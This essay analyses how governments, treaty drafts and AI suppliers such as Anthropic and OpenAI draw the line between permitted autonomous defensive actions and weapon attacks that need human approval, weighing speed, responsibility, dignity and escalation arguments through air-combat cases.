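The governments in these talks often use the same words for different weapons. British policy is the most explicit about defence. The Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. People can provide this by supervising the weapon in real time or by setting limits beforehand. The ministry opposes a strict requirement for real-time control, giving the example of a ship whose defences may have to fire at hypersonic missiles faster than a person can react.

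France's Defence Ethics Committee, which advises the armed forces minister, recommended in 2021 that the country renounce fully autonomous lethal weapons. It distinguished these from weapons to which commanders assign tasks such as identification, interception and engagement, within limits of time and space. Commanders using such weapons must maintain their own understanding of the situation. The committee also wanted research to continue, partly so that France could defend itself against an enemy's fully autonomous weapons. This reason is close to the "countermeasures" exception in the January draft.

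In a 2018 position paper for the CCW, China defined lethal autonomous weapons very narrowly, by five characteristics: the weapon is lethal, no human intervenes at any stage, nobody can stop it once it has started, its effects are indiscriminate, and it learns in ways that go beyond human expectations. Hardly any weapon that an air force would want to buy has all five, so China could support a ban under this definition without giving up much.

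Russia accepted in a 2022 working paper that people should be able to intervene and deactivate autonomous weapons, but insisted that each state choose its own form of control. It defined these weapons as uncrewed equipment "other than ordnance", which seems to exclude missiles and bombs. In a 2024 paper that Jurist cites, Russia argued that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests.

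The table applies these policies to two weapons from earlier examples. The governments haven't ruled on either case, so the entries are inferences.

| Country | Interceptor that a pilot can switch off | Wingman out of contact, free to attack any fighter of one type for 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | Acceptable | Possibly acceptable, if the limits set beforehand are tight enough |
| France | Acceptable within set limits | Doubtful, because the commander can no longer follow the situation |
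| China | Outside its 2018 definition, because a person can stop it | Outside it too, unless the wingman also learns and strikes indiscriminately |
| Russia | Probably outside its definition, as ordnance | Within its definition, but existing law would be enough |

Like the United States, all four would apparently allow the interceptor. The disagreement is over the wingman, though only France's policy gives much reason to expect a refusal.

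### Anthropic and "any lawful use"

Without a treaty, a supplier's contract can set stricter limits than the law. Anthropic, an American AI company, sold the Pentagon its Claude models on terms that barred their use for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons operating without human oversight. According to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department on 9 January 2026 to require suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to remove the two restrictions.

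Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave reliability as the reason for the limit on weapons. Varella quotes him as saying that frontier AI systems were "simply not reliable enough" for fully autonomous weapons, and that the oversight needed to protect civilians and soldiers didn't yet exist. In a public statement in February, however, he wrote that such weapons might prove critical to national defence, and that the company had offered to work with the Pentagon on making them more reliable.

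The Pentagon replied that it did not want to use AI for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons without human involvement, but that a private company should not dictate how the armed forces operate. It said elected officials and the law should set the limits. The government also argued in court that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, because a supplier that disapproved of an operation might interfere with it.

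Missile defence became the test case for suppliers' terms. The Washington Post reported in February that the Pentagon's technology chief had asked Amodei whether the military could use Claude to help shoot down a nuclear missile heading for the United States. According to a defence official, Amodei answered that the Pentagon could call Anthropic and they would work it out. Anthropic called this account false and said it had agreed to let the military use Claude for missile defence.

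If the official's version is right, the Pentagon had good reason to object, because there is no time to call a supplier while a missile is in the air. If Anthropic's version is right, an exception agreed beforehand had already dealt with the problem, and the two sides were arguing about other weapons. The Pentagon could still object that no contract can list every emergency.

This has little to do with a fighter's defences. A missile-warning processor needs a small, fast program that always gives the same output for the same input, so a large language model would be an odd choice. Claude is more likely to matter in command software that sorts sensor reports and proposes targets, where it is harder to identify the human decision.

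After Anthropic refused, the government designated it a supply-chain risk. Within hours, OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon. The agreement reportedly bars OpenAI's models from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". This may forbid very little, since the US directive doesn't require human control of each attack. The clause would become stricter if Congress or a treaty required human control, but the Geneva outcome makes a treaty unlikely before 2028.

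Varella reports that the military kept using Claude in the war with Iran while it arranged a replacement. Its continued use is hard to reconcile with the idea that the product was dangerous, although replacing software in wartime takes time and the government was worried about what the company might do later.

Courts have ruled differently on two designations made under different laws. In August, a federal court in California found that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September, a federal appeals court upheld the other two to one, with the majority accepting the government's argument about the company's influence over its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) reports that the company sought a rehearing on 13 October. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert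 Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The cases concern free speech and procurement law, so a win for either side would not decide whether software may choose a target.

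## Do the reasons for the line hold?

Treaty drafts, national policies and suppliers' contracts set different limits on autonomy, partly because people defend those limits for different reasons. Under the usual line, software may release flares, jam radars, evade missiles and perhaps shoot them down, but a person must decide on other attacks. The common reasons for letting software act in defence are speed, the kind of target, the setting and the limited harm a mistake would do. Responsibility and dignity are the common reasons for having a person decide to kill.

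### Why software may act in defence

In a 2013 report, Christof Heyns, then the United Nations special rapporteur on unlawful killings, wrote that the pace of war had in some respects made humans "the weakest link in the military arsenal". Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, expected that air combat would often leave people too little time to make decisions about survival. Both opposed autonomous weapons and were describing the pressure to build them. Whether speed rules out a human decision is an empirical question, and simple arithmetic shows that it can when a missile is fired from close range.

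Annett and Giordano (2025) reply in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* that human delay can be worthwhile because it allows more accurate judgment. Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* suggests that armed forces may need to design autonomous weapons to run at human speed. This is good advice when extra seconds bring new information, as they probably would have for the Tornado in 2003, but it doesn't help a pilot with a missile three seconds away.

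The need for speed shows only that a person can't decide in time, which doesn't make the action acceptable. A weapon that had to hit a crowd before people scattered would also have to act too quickly for a person to approve the strike. Anyone who relies on speed therefore needs a second reason, such as that the target is a missile.

The ICRC argues that missiles, tanks, military radars and warships are safer targets for autonomous weapons because they are unlikely to turn into civilian objects before the strike. But tanks and warships have people in them. Al-Monitor (2026) reports that in August 2026 the UN secretary-general and the ICRC's president warned that the world was close to crossing a "moral red line", the targeting of humans by autonomous machines. Yet the ICRC's proposed ban would not cover a weapon that attacks crewed fighters or a warship with 300 sailors on board.

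The ICRC's argument from the type of target is good as far as mistakes are concerned, since a warship is much easier to classify than a person. But it is fully convincing only when nobody is inside the target, because it doesn't explain why killing 300 sailors without a human choice would be more acceptable than killing one soldier that way.

Supporters of automatic defences also point to the narrow settings in which they work. The ICRC notes that many are fixed in place and that some users put up barriers to keep civilians out. An aircraft in flight can't stay in one place or put barriers around itself. At 250 m/s it covers 150 km in ten minutes, which could take it from empty sea to a busy airliner route. The pilot or the software would therefore have to switch an interceptor on and off by area.

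War also makes a weapon less predictable than peacetime tests suggest, because enemies try to deceive it and it may interact with their systems in ways nobody foresaw. Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, adds that software trained in cities could work as designed and still flag ordinary behaviour in the countryside as hostile. Testers can measure some of this, but less is public. For example, Rebecca Grant reported in Air & Space Forces Magazine in 2014 that land-based Phalanx guns had made more than 100 intercepts at bases in Iraq by 2010, but gave no count of misses or mistaken shots.

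The harm a mistake could do is the most useful of these four reasons, because it can be compared with the harm of doing nothing. *Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making* (Stumborg, Roh and Rosen, 2021), a study for the US Navy, describes lethal autonomous weapons as perhaps the greatest concern about military AI because their harm is irreversible. Wasting a flare, by contrast, does little harm. But an action that does little harm on average can still cause a rare disaster. If one use of a jammer in 100,000 led to a collision that killed 300 people, the average would be only 0.003 deaths per use, and those killed could all be people who gained nothing from the jamming.

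### Who answers for a death

Sparrow mainly argues that a war can be just only if somebody can bear responsibility for the deaths in it. He regards this as the least respect we owe an enemy, and thinks that grieving relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why.

Sparrow imagines an uncrewed aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have clearly surrendered, and asks who should be put on trial. The programmers may have warned the buyers about the risk, and they couldn't predict what a machine that learns would do. The commander sent the aircraft but didn't control its choice. The machine can't be punished in any sense that would matter to it. Sparrow argues that if nobody can be held responsible, using the weapon is wrong.

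Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, disputes the step about the commander. Himmelreich says a person controls an outcome if, in all relevantly similar situations, it would occur if they gave some order and would not occur otherwise. A commander who launches a radar-hunting drone doesn't control which radar it hits, but does control whether people in the area face the risk of a mistaken strike, because the drone wouldn't be there without the order. Himmelreich thinks this is enough to make the commander at least partly responsible, which may mean having to explain and apologise rather than being to blame.

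Filler goes further and attributes any gap in accountability to deliberate or negligent choices by institutions. A ship's captain is accountable for a collision even if she was asleep in her cabin. Filler worries that commanders will use software as a "moral car wash", treating an attack as technically authorised instead of as their own decision. Robillard similarly concludes in *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons Is Getting Wrong* (2017) that there are no killer robots, "just us".

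Critics can reply that naming a responsible person is easier than showing that the person had real control. *Why Command Responsibility May Not Be a Solution* (2023) examines how courts have interpreted the control requirement and whether commanders could meet it with non-human subordinates. Heyns doubted that commanders would understand the programming well enough to be criminally liable. As possible remedies, he listed assigning responsibility in advance and requiring weapons to record what they do.

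A commander's responsibility depends heavily on what they know about the weapon. Himmelreich sets this aside and discusses only control, but a commander can hardly be held responsible for a risk that nobody could estimate. When a pilot arms a well-tested interceptor for ten minutes over the sea, responsibility for what it hits is fairly clear. Sparrow's argument is much stronger when a commander launches software that has learned to choose targets in ways its own developers can't explain. Testers can check how well users predict what a weapon will do, although they can't test the moral principle itself.

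Sparrow also noticed that the problem remains when a person gives the final approval. If a pilot fires at an icon that software has wrongly labelled as hostile, it is unclear how much of the mistake is the pilot's. The responsibility argument is therefore a reason to control identification software as well as weapon release.

### What the person killed is owed

Heyns had another objection, which would apply even if somebody accepted responsibility and the machines saved lives on average. He reported the belief that a human must make any decision to use lethal force and take on the moral cost of each life lost. "War without reflection is mechanical slaughter", he told the UN Human Rights Council, according to UN News' *UN human rights expert urges global pause in creation of robots*. Human Rights Watch similarly argues that machines can't understand or respect the value of the life they take.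 No experiment could settle this objection, because it is a claim about what people owe each other.

People already kill with little reflection, which casts some doubt on this argument. A fighter pilot may fire at a symbol 40 km away, and the pilot under attack would probably notice no difference if software had made the choice. But a human pilot can still decline to fire, and Heyns pointed out that human soldiers sometimes show more compassion than the law demands. A pilot might let a badly damaged bomber fly home even though it is a lawful target, while a machine built to meet the legal minimum would shoot it down.

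A harder objection is that a ban could lead to more civilian deaths. If autonomous weapons killed one civilian for every three that human pilots would have killed in the same battles, two of every three civilians killed under a ban would otherwise have lived. Heyns accepted that consequence, writing that if machine killing is inherently wrong, no level of technical competence can justify it. Filler replies that a commander who rejects a more precise weapon for the sake of moral safety is accepting avoidable deaths.

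An absolute ban on these grounds seems hard to defend to the families of those two civilians. A weaker, more plausible version would require software that chooses to kill people to perform much better than humans. Neither version gives any reason to stop software from releasing a flare or destroying a missile.

### A jammer, a decoy and people elsewhere

The four hypothetical cases below run roughly from easiest to hardest: a jammer blinds a radar that civilians use, a missile diverted by a decoy lands somewhere else, software fires back at a crewed launcher, and an uncrewed fighter shoots first.

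In the first case, a radar is guiding a missile towards a fighter, and civilian air traffic controllers use the same radar. The fighter jams it automatically. Speed is a good reason to allow this for the first few seconds, and the target is certainly an object. No one has chosen to kill anybody, so the dignity argument has no force. But whether an error does little harm depends on how long the jamming lasts. In ten seconds, the controllers may miss a sweep or two of the radar. In ten minutes, two airliners flying towards each other at 250 m/s each would close by 300 km.

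The airliners' own collision warnings would help, but pilots often fail to follow them correctly. A sensible design might let the software jam a shared radar for 30 seconds, then require a person to extend the jamming. Mission planners would also have to mark the shared radars on the map beforehand, since the jammer can't identify from a radar's signal who else depends on it.

In the second case, flares or a jammer save the aircraft, and the missile comes down somewhere else. Speed and the kind of target both favour automatic release. The setting is less predictable than it looks, because nobody knows where the missile will land, even if the flare behaves as expected. If the missile kills everyone within an area of 1,000 square metres, it will kill an average of three people in a town with 3,000 people per square kilometre, and 0.01 on farmland with ten people per square kilometre. Three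 deaths would be more than the loss of a fighter's crew, but without the flare, the burning fighter might fall on the same town.

In Sparrow's comparison with artillery, the officer who orders a shot is responsible if the shell lands off target, because the officer accepted that risk. By the same reasoning, most of the responsibility for a stray missile lies with the people who fired it, because they created the danger that the defender diverted. The defender's commanders are still responsible for routing a jet over a town if they had a safer route.

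This argument would be weaker if the decoy could steer the missile. Luring the missile towards an uncrewed wingman to save the fighter would be well worthwhile. But if the software lured it towards an airliner because that was the easiest way to save the fighter, it would be choosing victims, even though it had fired nothing.

### Firing at the launcher and firing first

In the third case, the software detects a missile launch and automatically fires back at the launcher, a vehicle with three people in it. Speed is a weaker reason for firing automatically here than it seems. Suppose the enemy missile is launched from 20 km away and averages 1,000 m/s, so it arrives in 20 seconds. If the fighter fires back two seconds after the launch and its missile averages 800 m/s, that missile reaches the launcher 27 seconds after the launch, too late to stop the one already in flight.

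The response could still prevent later shots. If the launcher fires every ten seconds, it will have fired three missiles by the time it is hit at 27 seconds. A pilot who takes seven seconds to approve the response would delay the hit to 34 seconds, giving the launcher time to fire a fourth. Waiting for human approval could therefore do real harm, because the fourth missile might kill somebody in the formation. But the harm is smaller than people might expect from the word "self-defence", and the formation might have moved out of range by then.

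The other reasons mostly fail. The launcher is an object, but like a bomber it has a crew. An error of one degree in the direction of the launch puts the target about 350 m off at 20 km, so in a village the aircraft could hit the wrong lorry. If the attacker used a shoulder-fired missile, the target is a person, and the same automatic response would make the system an anti-personnel weapon of the kind the ICRC wants to ban.

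The best argument for returning fire automatically is that a launch is strong evidence of hostility. Heyns allowed that a weapon set only to return fire on a traditional battlefield might sometimes comply with the law of war. But his dignity objection covered enemy fighters as well as civilians, so it would still apply to the launcher's crew. Grant asked whether a pre-emptive autonomous attack on a missile launch site would meet the Pentagon's criteria for defence, but in that case there would be no launch to serve as evidence of hostility.

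In the fourth case, an uncrewed fighter is escorting four crewed jets. Its software predicts that an approaching fighter will attack, and it shoots that fighter down. Waiting could be fatal, but the software now has to judge what the other pilot is about to do as well as identify the aircraft. If it estimates a 90% chance that the aircraft is an enemy and a 40% chance that an enemy would attack, the chance that it is preventing an attack is 0.9 × 0.4 = 36%. That is below the 50% that the false-alarm formula requires when the aircraft on both sides are valued equally.

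In open war, the 40% hardly matters, because an enemy fighter is normally a lawful target whether or not it is about to shoot. The main risk is then the 10% chance of hitting somebody else. In a crisis before any fighting, the same shot could start a war. A person has to tell the software which situation it is in, and governments may disagree about which one it is.

Filler warns that such predictions can lower the threshold for shooting first, because a precise-looking number makes violence feel like risk management. The table contains a judgment on each case, with the six reasons used as tests of whether software should act without approval.

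| Test | Shared radar | Decoyed missile | Crewed launcher | Shooting first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there too little time for a person? | Yes, at first | Yes, at close range | Seldom, for the missile in flight | Sometimes, if the prediction is right |
| Is the target only an object? | Yes | Yes | No | No, if the enemy aircraft has a crew |
| Is the setting predictable? | If planners know who uses the radar | Not where the missile lands | Partly | Rarely |
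| Is a mistake cheap? | If the jamming is brief | Usually, away from towns | No | No |
| Is it clear who is responsible? | Yes | Mostly the attacker | Yes, if a pilot armed a well-tested mode | Only within tight limits |
| Does it avoid a machine's choice to kill? | Yes | Yes, unless the decoy steers the missile at people | No | No, if the enemy aircraft has a crew |

### Other places to draw the line

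A line between people and objects is simple, but crewed vehicles would have to count as people. The rule would permit autonomous interceptors, decoys and attacks on empty drones, but a human would have to decide on attacks against the launcher and the crewed fighter. It would also forbid some existing weapons, such as the Harpy, which may kill the crew of the radar it hits. Armed forces are unlikely to accept that ban.

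Stumborg and colleagues are concerned with reversibility, which separates jamming from missiles quite well. But destroying an incoming missile is also irreversible, and few people would regret its loss. Jamming a shared radar can cause permanent harm too, because the radar picture returns when the jammer stops but a collision in the meantime can't be undone. Reversibility is more useful as a reason to set time limits than as a boundary between permitted and forbidden weapons.

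A third possible line separates stopping force already on its way from using force against whoever might send more. Flares, evasion and interceptors stop a missile in flight. Firing at the launcher punishes one attack and prevents the next, while shooting first prevents an attack that may never come. This distinction explains why "defensive" is a persuasive description of an interceptor but much less so of an escort fighter. Its weakness is that commanders sometimes have to prevent the next attack to survive.

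The most useful test may be whether anyone would die if the software worked exactly as intended. Flares and interceptors pass because they are used against missiles, but a successful shot at a crewed launcher would kill three people, so a person should choose it. For actions that pass, air forces would still have to ask whom a mistake could hurt, since the Patriot crews that shot down friendly aircraft in 2003 also meant to destroy only missiles.

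### The case for more autonomy

Machines might identify targets better than people. Heyns, though a critic, agreed that sensors can be more precise in some settings and that machines wouldn't act out of revenge, panic or fear. A robot could move closer to an unknown figure and "shoot second", where a frightened soldier may shoot at once. Some lawyers argue that if machines complied with the law better than people, armed forces could have a duty to use them.

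This claim is empirical, but the public evidence for combat aircraft is poor. In 1988 the Aegis system's data correctly showed an Iranian airliner climbing, but the crew of the *Vincennes* took it for a descending fighter and shot it down. In 2003, however, Patriot's computer mistook a Tornado for a missile. To show with the usual 95% confidence that a system makes fewer than one false identification per 1,000 contacts, an air force would need about 3,000 independent trials without an error. The trials would have to include jamming, decoys, damaged friendly jets and airliners. The X-62A has only 27 published intercepts, all of one known aircraft.

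Even good results would not prove that software should fire alone. In the students' vehicle task, people working with imperfect software made fewer mistakes than the software by itself. The software alone should be compared with the same software plus a pilot who has time to object. Filler adds that consistency doesn't make a machine moral, because a machine that never acts out of revenge also can't recognise a reason for mercy.

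Another argument is that opponents won't keep human oversight. Sparrow predicted that once one country could field weapons without it, every country would have a powerful incentive to follow, because the slower side would lose and because enemies would attack the communications that oversight requires. This forecast about behaviour is at least plausible, since states are buying more autonomous aircraft and jamming does threaten their communications links. But public sources describe no air battle in which fighters that chose their own targets beat fighters that waited for human approval.

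Even if the forecast is right, it justifies automating only the decisions in which speed gives an advantage. Deciding faster doesn't help an air force if it shoots down its own jets. An air force could also respond to a faster opponent with better decoys and interceptors, or by keeping crewed aircraft further back, before it let machines choose human targets.

The most attractive argument for uncrewed wingmen is that they may give pilots more time. Davit Khachatryan, a legal researcher, writes in the Lieber Institute's *Clarity and Consequence* (2025) that wingmen could fly in front, draw missile fire and show the pilot more of what is ahead. A pilot who isn't dodging missiles can check for civilians and abort if something looks wrong.

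Khachatryan expects the law to hold such a pilot to a higher standard. The law of war judges attackers by the information reasonably available to them, so a mistake that would be excusable in a chaotic fight is harder to excuse when the pilot has a clear picture and an extra 20 seconds. But the pilot may trust the wingman's identification too much, or fail to notice that jamming has corrupted it. The Lieber Institute article calls for realistic trials with jamming, decoys and civilian traffic before anyone claims the benefit is real.

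This is a good case for more autonomy in flying, sensing and drawing fire, but it counts against autonomy in weapon release, because the whole benefit is that a person has longer to think. Similarly, Annett and Giordano would give software more freedom to collect and classify information but require a person to approve targets and attacks immediately beforehand.

### The case for a tighter line

Grant predicted in 2014 that allowing autonomy only for defence would soon be "too small a fig leaf". The 2023 directive partly supports her, because it extended the defensive exemption to networked weapons and uncrewed vehicles. Heyns gave an earlier example, Britain's Taranis drone prototype, which he described as able to engage a target only with authorisation, but also able to "defend itself against enemy aircraft". Such self-defence could cover much of air combat.

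Anyone can check whether the meaning of "defensive" broadens over time, mostly by comparing the wording of the texts that use it. Showing that commanders have used the broader meaning to let software attack crewed aircraft would take operational records, and no such records are public. Drafters could limit the broadening in advance by naming the permitted target, such as a missile in flight, instead of the purpose.

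Automatic responses could also turn an accident into a battle. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes the fear of "flash wars", in which the speed of autonomous weapons leads to escalation that nobody intended. A simple model shows what matters. Suppose each shot provokes *r* further shots on average, counting both sides. If *r* is below 1, one accidental shot leads on average to a total of

1 / (1 − *r*) shots.

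The average is two shots at *r* = 0.5 and ten at *r* = 0.9. If *r* is 1 or more, the average has no limit until the forces run out of weapons or somebody stops them. An automatic interceptor adds nothing to *r* if it hits only missiles. Automatic fire at launchers could raise *r* sharply, while a pilot who pauses to ask headquarters would lower it.

The best direct evidence is a wargame in RAND's 2020 report *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, in which the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. The researchers also concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals that an opponent wants to de-escalate. A fighter that turns away may be sending such a signal or repositioning for another attack.

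One game can show that this kind of escalation is possible, but it can't show how often it would happen. Players also switched their systems to different levels of autonomy to signal resolve, so turning on an automatic mode could itself alarm an opponent before any shot. But shooting down a drone kills nobody, which might make it easier for a government to let the matter drop. Even so, a rule that protected only people would allow attacks on uncrewed aircraft, and those attacks could still lead to escalation.

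Governments could reduce this risk without settling the moral questions. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modelled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement, to share information about military systems that use machine learning. Breaking Defense reports that the retired submarine commander Tom Shugart drew up options ranging from an American statement of norms to negotiations with China, and helped build an exercise about a South China Sea crisis to test them. Such agreements would be most useful when both sides want to avoid a war but their aircraft have already fired.

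The last argument for tightening is the technical claim that software built to evade missiles can help in an attack. Some evidence supports this, since the X-62A flew both missile-evasion tests and intercepts of a crewed jet. Heyns warned that a dangerous capability might arrive almost unnoticed, because robotic technology develops in small steps and the same platform can serve lethal and non-lethal purposes.

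Banning the shared software would be a mistake because it would also remove tools that could save pilots. Developers can separate the skills from the permission to use them by having independent code block weapon release until a person approves. Inspectors would have to recheck the block after each update, including updates that the developer describes as improving only evasion.
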